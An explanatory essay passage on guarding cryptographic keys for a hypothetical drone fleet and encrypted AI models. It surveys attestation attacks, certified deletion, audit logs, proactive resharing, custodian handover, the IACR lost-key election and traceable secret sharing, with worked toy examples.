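In autumn 2025 researchers published two attacks on the attestation of server processors by people with physical access to them. An employee of Ritual, a company that uses such processors, gives the dates and costs in the essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, a general name for enclaves and similar protected areas.)

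| Attack | Disclosed | Equipment | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 30 September 2025 | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes | A key that signs false attestations for an older type of Intel server |
| TEE.fail | 28 October 2025 | Under $1,000 | About 15 minutes | The same for newer Intel servers |

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines that Intel's own checks rated as trusted. With those keys, they could sign reports for software that ran with no protection. They also extracted signing keys from a protected system on an AMD server. Earlier researchers had estimated that the equipment cost around $170,000, which had made such attacks seem limited to well-funded laboratories.

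The attack also affects decryption gates. According to The Hacker News (2025), the stolen keys let an attacker defeat Nvidia's protection for AI processors and run AI workloads outside any protected area. Custodians who release a model's data key to any machine with a valid attestation could therefore be sending it to an ordinary computer.

Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks of this kind to be outside the protection they promise. Intel has said it can't fix the weakness in existing processors with an update, so those processors will remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

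An auditor of a force-gating key often can't rely on guards to keep attackers away from the server, as most cloud customers reasonably can, because the server's owner is the suspect. The technical office could extract an attestation key from one of its own servers in an afternoon. It could then generate the drone key on a laptop, keep a copy, and present a valid attestation that the key had never left protected hardware. The attacks were on server processors, not HSMs, which makers design to resist the person holding them. An HSM's attestation is therefore worth more, though it still depends on the maker and on nobody having found a similar attack.

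Chuang and colleagues report that some operators have since begun to check that a machine is in a secure data centre, or to accept only listed processors in known places. Intel has also specified a way for an operator to sign for the processors in its custody. These measures make the attacks harder, but the auditor then relies on whoever guards the building, which for three of the five drone custodians in the earlier example is the interior ministry.

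The Ritual employee also argues that Intel and AMD probably keep the root keys of the processors they sell, so a government could secretly order either company to hand them over. The employee calls this concern speculative. An attestation can't rule it out, because one signed with a surrendered key would look the same as a genuine one.

### Data that nobody can copy

Ordinary data can always be copied, but physics rules out a general method of copying quantum states. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2020) uses this to let someone prove that they have destroyed an encrypted message without reading it.

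A sender can write a 0 or a 1 into a quantum bit in two ways, called here upright and diagonal. Reading the bit the way it was written gives the right answer, while reading it the other way gives a random answer and destroys the original. The sender hides the message with a mask written in upright quantum bits and mixes in diagonal ones as checks. Only the sender knows which bits are checks until it gives the recipient the decryption key.

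To delete the message, the recipient reads every quantum bit diagonally and reports the results. This destroys the values stored in the upright ones, so the recipient can't decrypt the message even after learning the key. The sender compares the report with the check bits. A recipient who had secretly read everything upright to save the mask would have to guess the check bits, and with 20 of them, the chance of guessing them all is about one in a million. The full scheme also deals with recipients who cheat on only a few positions.

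*Secret Sharing with Certified Deletion* (Bartusek and Raizes, 2024) extends the idea to shares. A dealer splits an ordinary secret into quantum shares, and anyone who holds a share can prove to the dealer that they destroyed it. In one of the paper's schemes, a thief who steals shares over many years learns nothing as long as they never hold a quorum of shares that haven't been provably deleted.

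In both schemes the recipient convinces the sender, but the trusted dealer problem requires the sender to convince the recipient. The dealer knew the 6 as an ordinary number before putting it into quantum form and could have written it down at any time, and the certificates don't cover a written copy.

Both papers contain definitions and proofs but no experiments. Broadbent and Islam's scheme needs only equipment that can prepare and measure single quantum bits, and such equipment already exists. But a custodian would have to keep a quantum share undisturbed for years, which no quantum memory can do.

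A more distant possibility is a signing key that even the dealer can't copy. *One-Shot Signatures and Applications to Hybrid Quantum/Classical Authentication* (Amos, Georgiou, Kiayias and Zhandry, 2020) proposes such a key, in the form of a quantum state. Each key can sign only one message. Using one would require a quantum computer, and drones that could check a new kind of signature.

### Who the evidence convinces

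With ordinary keys, how sure anyone can be that no hidden copy exists depends on whether they helped generate the key. Suppose the supreme court helped generate a 5 of 5 key, which is safe as long as one custodian is honest. The court knows that it followed the protocol and has good reason to trust its equipment, so it can rule out a hidden copy whatever the other four custodians did.

With a 3-of-5 key, the court can't confirm on its own that no hidden copy exists, because it has to trust that no three of the other four custodians have secretly pooled their shares.

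An outsider is in a weaker position with either key. The public record of the three-custodian example contains three pairs of commitments (8 and 4, 9 and 16, and 6 and 2). If the custodians had lent a clerk their long-term signing keys, the clerk could have picked all three lines alone, produced the same record, and known that the key was 6. An outsider can use the record to check the arithmetic, but can't tell from it whether three separate parties did the work.

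Suppose again that each custodian has an invented 10 per cent chance, independently of the others, of being dishonest or losing control of its share. The remaining doubt would then be:

| Who is asking | 5 of 5 key | 3 of 5 key |
|---|---|---|
| The supreme court, which trusts itself and its device | None | 0.4%, if at least three of the other four fail |
| An outsider | 0.001%, if all five fail | 0.9%, if at least three of the five fail |

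Someone who watched the ceremony has fewer reasons to doubt the claim, but still can't tell whether the five custodians agreed on their numbers beforehand. An outsider who contributed a random line and then destroyed it can rule that out, but not that the custodians pooled their shares later.

The court also can't pass on its certainty that its share of a 5-of-5 key is safe, so parliament has to decide whether to believe the court.

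### Watching for use

A hidden copy of a signing key harms nobody until someone uses it, and using it produces a signature. Chiang, David and colleagues point out in *Detecting Rogue Decryption in (Threshold) Encryption via Self-Incriminating Proofs* that a signature is itself proof that someone carried out the signing operation.

Suppose the custodians enter every order in a public log when they sign it, and each drone stores every order it accepts. If an auditor finds that a drone has stored a validly signed order that isn't in the log, somebody has used the key outside the procedure. It may have been a dealer with a copy or three custodians who met in secret, and either would justify grounding the drones and replacing the key. To keep military plans secret, the log can contain a hash of each order combined with a random number, so that nobody can confirm a guess at the order.

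The auditor has to check the right drone's records. If a plotter sent one unlogged order to one drone in a fleet of 1,000, an auditor who read the records of 50 drones would have a 5 per cent chance of finding it. The plotter could also order the drone to erase its records or crash into the sea. The drone should therefore store its records where no order can change them, and send copies elsewhere whenever it has a connection.

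A stricter drone would reject any order that came without proof of being in the log. The owner of a hidden copy would have to announce the order publicly before the drone obeyed it, which protects much better than finding the order a week later. This requirement also gives the log's operators a veto, so they have to be as independent of the government as the custodians are. The drones also need another way to get orders if the log is unreachable.

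Even a perfect log can't show that no copy of the key exists. A plotter would save the copy for the day of the coup, so an auditor should expect ten years of matching records whether or not a copy exists.

Decryption normally leaves no such trace, but Chiang and colleagues propose new types of encryption that would leave one. In one type, the file opens only after the person decrypting it has published a signature on a blockchain, so even someone with a copied key would have to reveal the first use. In another, meant for groups, at least one of the custodians who decrypt a file gets proof that the group decrypted it, but the proof doesn't show which members took part.

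The first design depends on a working blockchain, and the second deters custodians only if they fear that one of them will talk. Neither design addresses people who decrypt a model once and keep the result. They also cannot expose the encryptor, who knew the data key from the start and so never has to use the custodians' key.

### What an auditor can sign

A useful certificate states each claim separately, together with what the auditor had to assume. For a 3 of 5 drone key that the custodians generated jointly in front of witnesses, the claims could be graded like this:

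| Claim | Can the auditor sign it? | Reason or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The commitments, proofs and signatures in the session record are consistent | Yes | Anyone can repeat the calculations |
| The drones inspected contain the public key from the record | Yes | The auditor compared them |
| Five custodians with five separate devices followed the published script | Yes, if the auditor attended | An absent auditor has to trust the witnesses and recordings |
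| Nobody knew the whole key when the ceremony ended | Only on an assumption | At most two custodians were dishonest or had subverted devices |
| A custodian's HSM can't export its share | Only on an assumption | The maker is honest, and nobody has forged the attestation or broken into the device |
| A particular device no longer contains a key or share | Only on an assumption | Its memory size is known, its hardware is unmodified and it had no help during the test |
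| Nobody has yet given a drone an order outside the procedure | Only on an assumption | The log and the records of every drone are complete |
| No three custodians have pooled their shares | No | Pooling doesn't change the shares |
| Nobody has decrypted a protected file without permission | No | Ordinary decryption leaves no trace |
| No hidden copy of the key exists | No | Someone with a copy can pass every test that an honest person can |

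## Replacing custodians without creating a copy

Even if no one has ever held a key, a thief can secretly copy it by collecting enough of its shares one at a time over several years. Suppose a spy copies the audit office's share of the 3-of-5 drone key in the first year, the parliamentary committee's in the fourth and the supreme court's in the ninth. The spy can now compute the key, despite never having had access to more than one custodian at once. If, for illustration, each custodian has a 2 per cent chance per year of leaking its share, independently of the others, the chance that at least three shares leak within ten years is 4.6 per cent.

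Resharing reduces this risk. The custodians replace their shares with new ones for the same key and delete the old ones, so a thief has to steal three shares between one replacement and the next. With yearly resharing, the ten-year risk in this example falls to 0.08 per cent.

### How custodians replace their shares

The standard method comes from *Proactive Secret Sharing* by Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, published in 1995. Each custodian picks a random line that has the value 0 at zero, and sends every other custodian one point on it. Each then adds the points to its old share. The added lines change the slope but not the height at zero, which is the key. With the key 6 and the shares 2, 9 and 5 from the earlier examples, and arithmetic modulo 11, this gives:

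| | Line | Custodian 1 | Custodian 2 | Custodian 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old shares | 6 + 7z | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Custodian 1 adds | 3z | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Custodian 2 adds | 4z | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Custodian 3 adds | 10z | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| New shares | 6 + 2z | 8 | 10 | 1 |

Custodians 1 and 2 can still recover the key from their new shares, since 2 × 8 − 10 = 6. But a thief who stole custodian 1's old share, 2, and later custodian 2's new share, 10, would get 2 × 2 − 10 = −6, which is 5 modulo 11. The thief can't correct the error because the shares lie on different lines, and every possible key has an old slope that fits the 2 and a new slope that fits the 10.

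Feldman's check works here too. Custodian 1 publishes a commitment to its slope, 2³ = 8, and custodian 2 confirms that its piece, 6, fits, because 2⁶ and 8² are both 18 modulo 23. The check fails if the height is anything other than 0. If custodian 1 had used 1 + 3z, custodian 2's piece would have been 7, and 2⁷ is 13, not 18. Without this check, one custodian could change the key from 6 to 7, and the drones would reject every later order. When everyone follows the rules, the public key stays at 18 and the drones need no update.

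Herzberg and colleagues assume that an intruder controls fewer than half of the custodians in any one period. A custodian whose computer is compromised during the resharing counts as controlled in both periods, since the intruder can see both the old share and the new one. The intruder may also have copied the key a custodian uses to sign its messages. The custodians therefore replace their signing keys first, and sign each new key with the old one. If the intruder announces a different new key, there will be two signed announcements in the same custodian's name, which exposes the theft.

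Nikov, Nikova and Preneel found attacks on existing schemes of this kind and published repairs. Custodians have to destroy all backups of their old shares. After resharing, one such backup is useless to its owner, but three from the same period still give the key. Custodians who used ChillDKG also have to destroy their original long-term secret keys, which can decrypt the old shares in the session record.

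### Handing the key to new custodians

A similar calculation can move the key to different people. Sharma and Srivastava (2026), in *PIVOT*, describe it for a service that answers private database queries, but the step works for any key that custodians split by Shamir's method. Suppose that custodians 1 and 2, who now hold 8 and 10, want to hand the key to three newcomers. They multiply their shares by the usual weights, 2 and −1, to get 5 and 1, which add up to 6. Each then splits its own number among the newcomers:

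| | Line | Newcomer 1 | Newcomer 2 | Newcomer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From custodian 1 | 5 + 4z | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| From custodian 2 | 1 + 8z | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| New shares | 6 + z | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The first two newcomers can recover the key, because 2 × 7 − 8 = 6, but nobody has computed it. The threshold can also change. To require three newcomers, the old custodians would use curves instead of lines. Anyone can check that custodian 1 passed on its real share. The public commitments show that 2 raised to the power of that share is 3. Custodian 1 doubled the share to get its 5, so the commitment it publishes for the 5 must be 3² = 9.

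Any quorum of custodians can give the key to a second committee, whether or not the others know. If three of the five custodians of the drone key did this secretly, all five could go on signing orders as before, and the drones would obey both committees because both use the same key. Witnesses and signed records can establish who belongs to the official committee, but they can't show that no other committee exists.

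### Why old shares stay dangerous

After resharing, an old share is useless with new ones, but enough old shares together can still recover the key. If the original custodians 1 and 2 kept their shares, 2 and 9, they can still recover the key, 6, decades after leaving office. Sharma and Srivastava, like Herzberg and colleagues, assume that honest custodians erase their old shares. Under strict conditions, a proof of erasure can show that a device no longer holds a share, but it can't rule out a copy on paper.

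Each complete change of custodians therefore leaves behind another group that may be able to use the drone key. Suppose, for illustration, that every custodian has a 10 per cent chance of keeping an old share and being willing to misuse it. The chance that at least three custodians in a group of five would do so is 0.9 per cent. After ten such groups, the chance that at least one group contains three or more such custodians is 8 per cent. Replacing custodians gradually does not avoid the problem, because two former custodians need only one more person from their period, who may still be in office.

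Resharing protects well against outsiders who steal shares slowly, but poorly against former custodians who conspire, because they keep their power until the key itself is replaced.

### What a new key requires

For a signing gate, the custodians run the key-generation protocol again, and someone must install the new public key in every machine, including those in storage or under repair. The installer must also remove the old public key, or the machine will accept commands signed with either key.

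The drones need a safe way to decide whether a new public key is genuine. If they accepted any key signed by the old one, a plotter with a hidden copy of the old key could install a public key of the plotter's own and lock the custodians out. Technicians should therefore install the new key by hand in front of witnesses, or the drones should require approval under separate keys that can authorise a replacement but not an order. Neither method works for a chip whose public key is wired in, such as Petrie's off-switch, so its owner would have to replace the chip.

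Replacing the custodians of a decryption gate requires decrypting the whole file, encrypting it with a new data key and destroying every old encrypted copy. Encrypting the existing data key under a new public key is not enough. In the earlier example, the encryptor encrypted the data key, 9, as the pair 8 and 2. If the file still uses that data key, a former quorum that kept the pair can use the old private key to recover the 9 and open the file. Re-encrypting the file exposes the model once more to the machine that does the work.

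Even this can't recall a copy that has already been decrypted, or an old encrypted file that someone has saved along with its locked data key. A new key protects only models that the former custodians don't yet have. Sharma and Srivastava count avoiding re-encryption as an advantage of resharing. It is one for a company replacing a broken server, but when a state removes a disloyal minister, leaving the data as it was means that the minister's old share still counts towards opening every file.

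### The election that nobody could decrypt

Protecting a key against theft and collusion makes it easier to lose. This happened in the 2025 election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main scholarly society for cryptographers. The IACR used the online voting system Helios and gave three trustees each part of the key needed to decrypt the result. All three parts were necessary. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that two trustees supplied their parts, but the third had irretrievably lost his, so the result could not be decrypted. The third trustee was Moti Yung, who co-wrote the 1995 paper on resharing.

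The IACR voided the vote and held a new one from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates and voters. Yung resigned as trustee, and Michel Abdalla replaced him. The association changed the threshold to 2 of 3 and promised clearer written procedures for handling the keys.

The original design had a purpose, which was to stop any two trustees from reading individual votes or learning the result by themselves. heise online's *WTF* observes that the cryptographers seem to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. The new threshold reverses that judgement, because two trustees can now collude. A commenter on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) proposed 3 of 5 instead. The proposal looks sound if each person has, say, a 5 per cent chance of losing a share and a 10 per cent chance of being dishonest, independently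 of the others:

| Split | Chance that too few shares survive | Chance of a dishonest quorum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 14% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The original choice was partly due to the software. The podcast episode *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2025) explains that Helios did not support a split in which some trustees could be absent. A key that needs every trustee is simple to build, since each trustee can generate a key pair and the group can combine the public keys. An organisation that switches to a 2 of 3 key in a hurry may choose a trusted dealer because that is quicker than distributed key generation, and so reintroduce the problem it had avoided.

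The IACR lost about a month. A state that lost the drone key would have to visit every drone, and one that lost the key to an encrypted model would permanently lose the model unless someone had kept an unencrypted copy.

### Restoring a lost share

As long as k custodians still have their shares, they can restore a missing one without assembling the key. Suppose custodian 3 loses its share, 1, after the resharing described above. If custodians 1 and 2 sent it their shares, 8 and 10, custodian 3 could work out both its missing share and the key. Herzberg and colleagues have them first disguise the shares with random lines that equal 0 at custodian 3's number instead of at zero.

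Custodian 1 picks 2(z − 3) and custodian 2 picks 5(z − 3), and they exchange pieces as before. The two lines add up to 7(z − 3), which modulo 11 is 8 for custodian 1 and 4 for custodian 2. Custodian 1 therefore sends 8 + 8 = 16, or 5, and custodian 2 sends 10 + 4 = 14, or 3. The line through these two points falls by 2 at each step, so its value at custodian 3's number is 1, which is the lost share. Its value at zero is 7, which is not the key and reveals nothing about it.

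The full protocol includes checks for custodians who send wrong numbers and for damaged shares that their custodians haven't noticed. Every custodian stores the public counterpart of everyone's share, here 2⁸ = 3, 2¹⁰ = 12 and 2¹ = 2. At each resharing, the group compares these lists and accepts the majority version. A custodian whose own entry is wrong needs its share restored.

Repairing a lost share would not have saved the IACR election, because its key needed all three shares and the two that remained were too few to restore the third. For the drone key, this method can repair up to two lost shares at a time. Its main danger is impersonation. If the interior ministry persuades three custodians that it speaks for the audit office, they will send it the audit office's share. The custodians should restore a share only in person, to someone whose appointment they have all confirmed. They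 should also reshare immediately afterwards, because the restored share is identical to the lost one, and whoever finds the missing device may be able to read it.

### Backups and escrow

Escrow means leaving a key with an outsider, such as a central bank or a notary, for use in an emergency. An escrow agent who holds the whole drone key can use it alone, just as a trusted dealer who kept a copy could. Whole-key backups like ICANN's are therefore unsuitable for a key that commands weapons.

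Backing up single shares is safer. If the supreme court keeps a second copy of its share, a thief has two places to steal it from but still gets only one share. The court can reduce that risk by splitting the backup among three of its own registries in different cities, so that any two can restore it. The custodians also have to keep to the separate storage places they agreed on when they generated the key.

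Share recovery is the better protection when one or two custodians lose their shares, because it needs no standing copy. Backups are worth their risk for larger disasters, such as a fire or an attack that destroys three shares at once, and especially for keys that nobody can replace. The owner of a drone fleet could accept a small chance of having to install a new public key in every drone, but the owner of chips with a wired-in key would lose the chips, and so has a stronger reason to pay for several well-separated backups of each share.

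### Custodians who sell or pool their shares

None of these measures stops custodians from deliberately giving their shares away. Cryptographers have tried to deter them by making leaks produce evidence. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a buyer who advertises $100 for each share. The buyer asks for the result of a calculation on the share, designed to remove anything that identifies the seller, instead of the share itself. This works with Shamir's scheme because the dealer knows every share and could have done the calculation, so the result isn't proof in court against the seller.

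The proposed remedy gives each custodian a share in two parts, one with a secret that the dealer doesn't know and one with a secret that only the dealer knows. The first part prevents the dealer from framing an honest custodian, even with the help of all the others, and the second helps the dealer trace a guilty one. The scheme has a real chance, but no certainty, of identifying a seller with evidence that a judge can check. Someone also has to obtain the material that the custodians sold, through a police raid or by posing as the buyer. The published construction works only for thresholds of four or more, which rules out the 3 of 5 drone key.

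Boneh, Partap and Rotem gave the first practical schemes in *Traceable Secret Sharing* (2024). Hoffmann, in *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem*, explains that shares in the 2021 scheme grow with the square of the secret's length. Boneh and colleagues consider the case where fewer than k custodians build their shares into a program or device and sell it. The device outputs the secret once the buyer adds the missing shares. An investigator can trace the sellers by running the device on chosen inputs, without looking inside. The investigator needs private tracing keys and so becomes another trusted party, although Dey, Hajra and colleagues (2026) propose letting a group of the participants do the tracing. Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) point out that the earlier schemes assume the shares are valid.

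This kind of tracing does not help against a full quorum. Three custodians of the drone key can sign an order together, so they do not need to sell anything. Goyal and colleagues also leave open the case where sellers run a joint calculation and hand over only its output.

Secret sharing with snitching is designed for conspiracies of k or more custodians, and leaves at least one conspirator with evidence against another. Dziembowski and colleagues reject the simpler approach of having the dealer sign every share, so that a signed share in the wrong hands counts as evidence, because the conspirators would just remove the signatures. Their scheme instead requires so much hashing to learn anything about the secret that the conspirators can't use a joint calculation to avoid leaving evidence. The custodians pay deposits in advance, and a program on a blockchain can confiscate the deposit of anyone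 proven guilty.

| Scheme | Whom it can expose | What it assumes | Needs a dealer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | Custodians who sell information about their shares | An investigator gets the material they sold; k is at least 4 | Yes |
| Boneh and colleagues | Fewer than k custodians who build a device from their shares | An investigator can run the device and has the tracing keys | Yes |
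| Dziembowski and colleagues | A quorum that rebuilds the secret | One conspirator betrays another, and no one person controls k of them | Yes |

All three need a dealer, so they are a poor choice for a jointly generated signing key. Using them to deter the custodians would bring back a party who knows the key. They fit encrypted files better, because the encryptor already knows the data key and can deal out traceable shares of it.

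Punishment is also a weak deterrent against a coup. A custodian who sells a share to a foreign buyer risks prosecution for years, but three custodians who use the drones to seize power may control the courts by the next morning, and losing their deposits will not deter them.

### What to do when a custodian changes

The custodians should agree on a procedure for each kind of change before they generate the key, and name successors in advance. Otherwise they will have to negotiate while a seat is empty, or while someone is threatening one of them.

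Coercion is the most urgent case. If soldiers occupy the audit office, the other four custodians can reshare the drone key among themselves and a standby successor, so that the audit office's old share can't be combined with the new ones. This works only while at least three custodians are free, and only if they all delete their old shares. Any three custodians could also use this procedure to remove the supreme court on a pretext, so the rules should require them to state a reason publicly and let the excluded custodian appeal.

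A new government needs a new key because its ministers have good cause to fear that three officials of the old government kept their shares. The public also has reason to fear that the new government will fill three of the five posts at once and so gain the key lawfully. A new key does not prevent this, but staggering the terms and limiting each government to two appointments reduces the danger. The new group must also pass the same tests of independence as the first.

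| Event | First step | What follows | New key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A custodian leaves on good terms | The successor's identity and appointment are confirmed in person | Handover to the new group within days; witnesses watch the destruction of the old device and backups | Once former custodians from one period, with any still serving, could form a quorum |
| A custodian dies or loses its device | The others treat the share as stolen and find out where the device and backups are | They restore the share for the successor, then reshare at once | If other shares from the same period may also have leaked |
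| A custodian is under threat | The others stop approving orders that depend on it | They reshare without it the same day | If the threat may have reached three custodians before the resharing |
| A new government replaces several custodians | The old group keeps the key until a court confirms the appointments | The new group generates its own key, and technicians install the public key in every drone | Always; encrypted models also need new data keys |
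| Fewer than three shares survive | The custodians look for backups that they hold separately | If they find none, they generate a new key and visit every drone | Always, unless backups restore a quorum |
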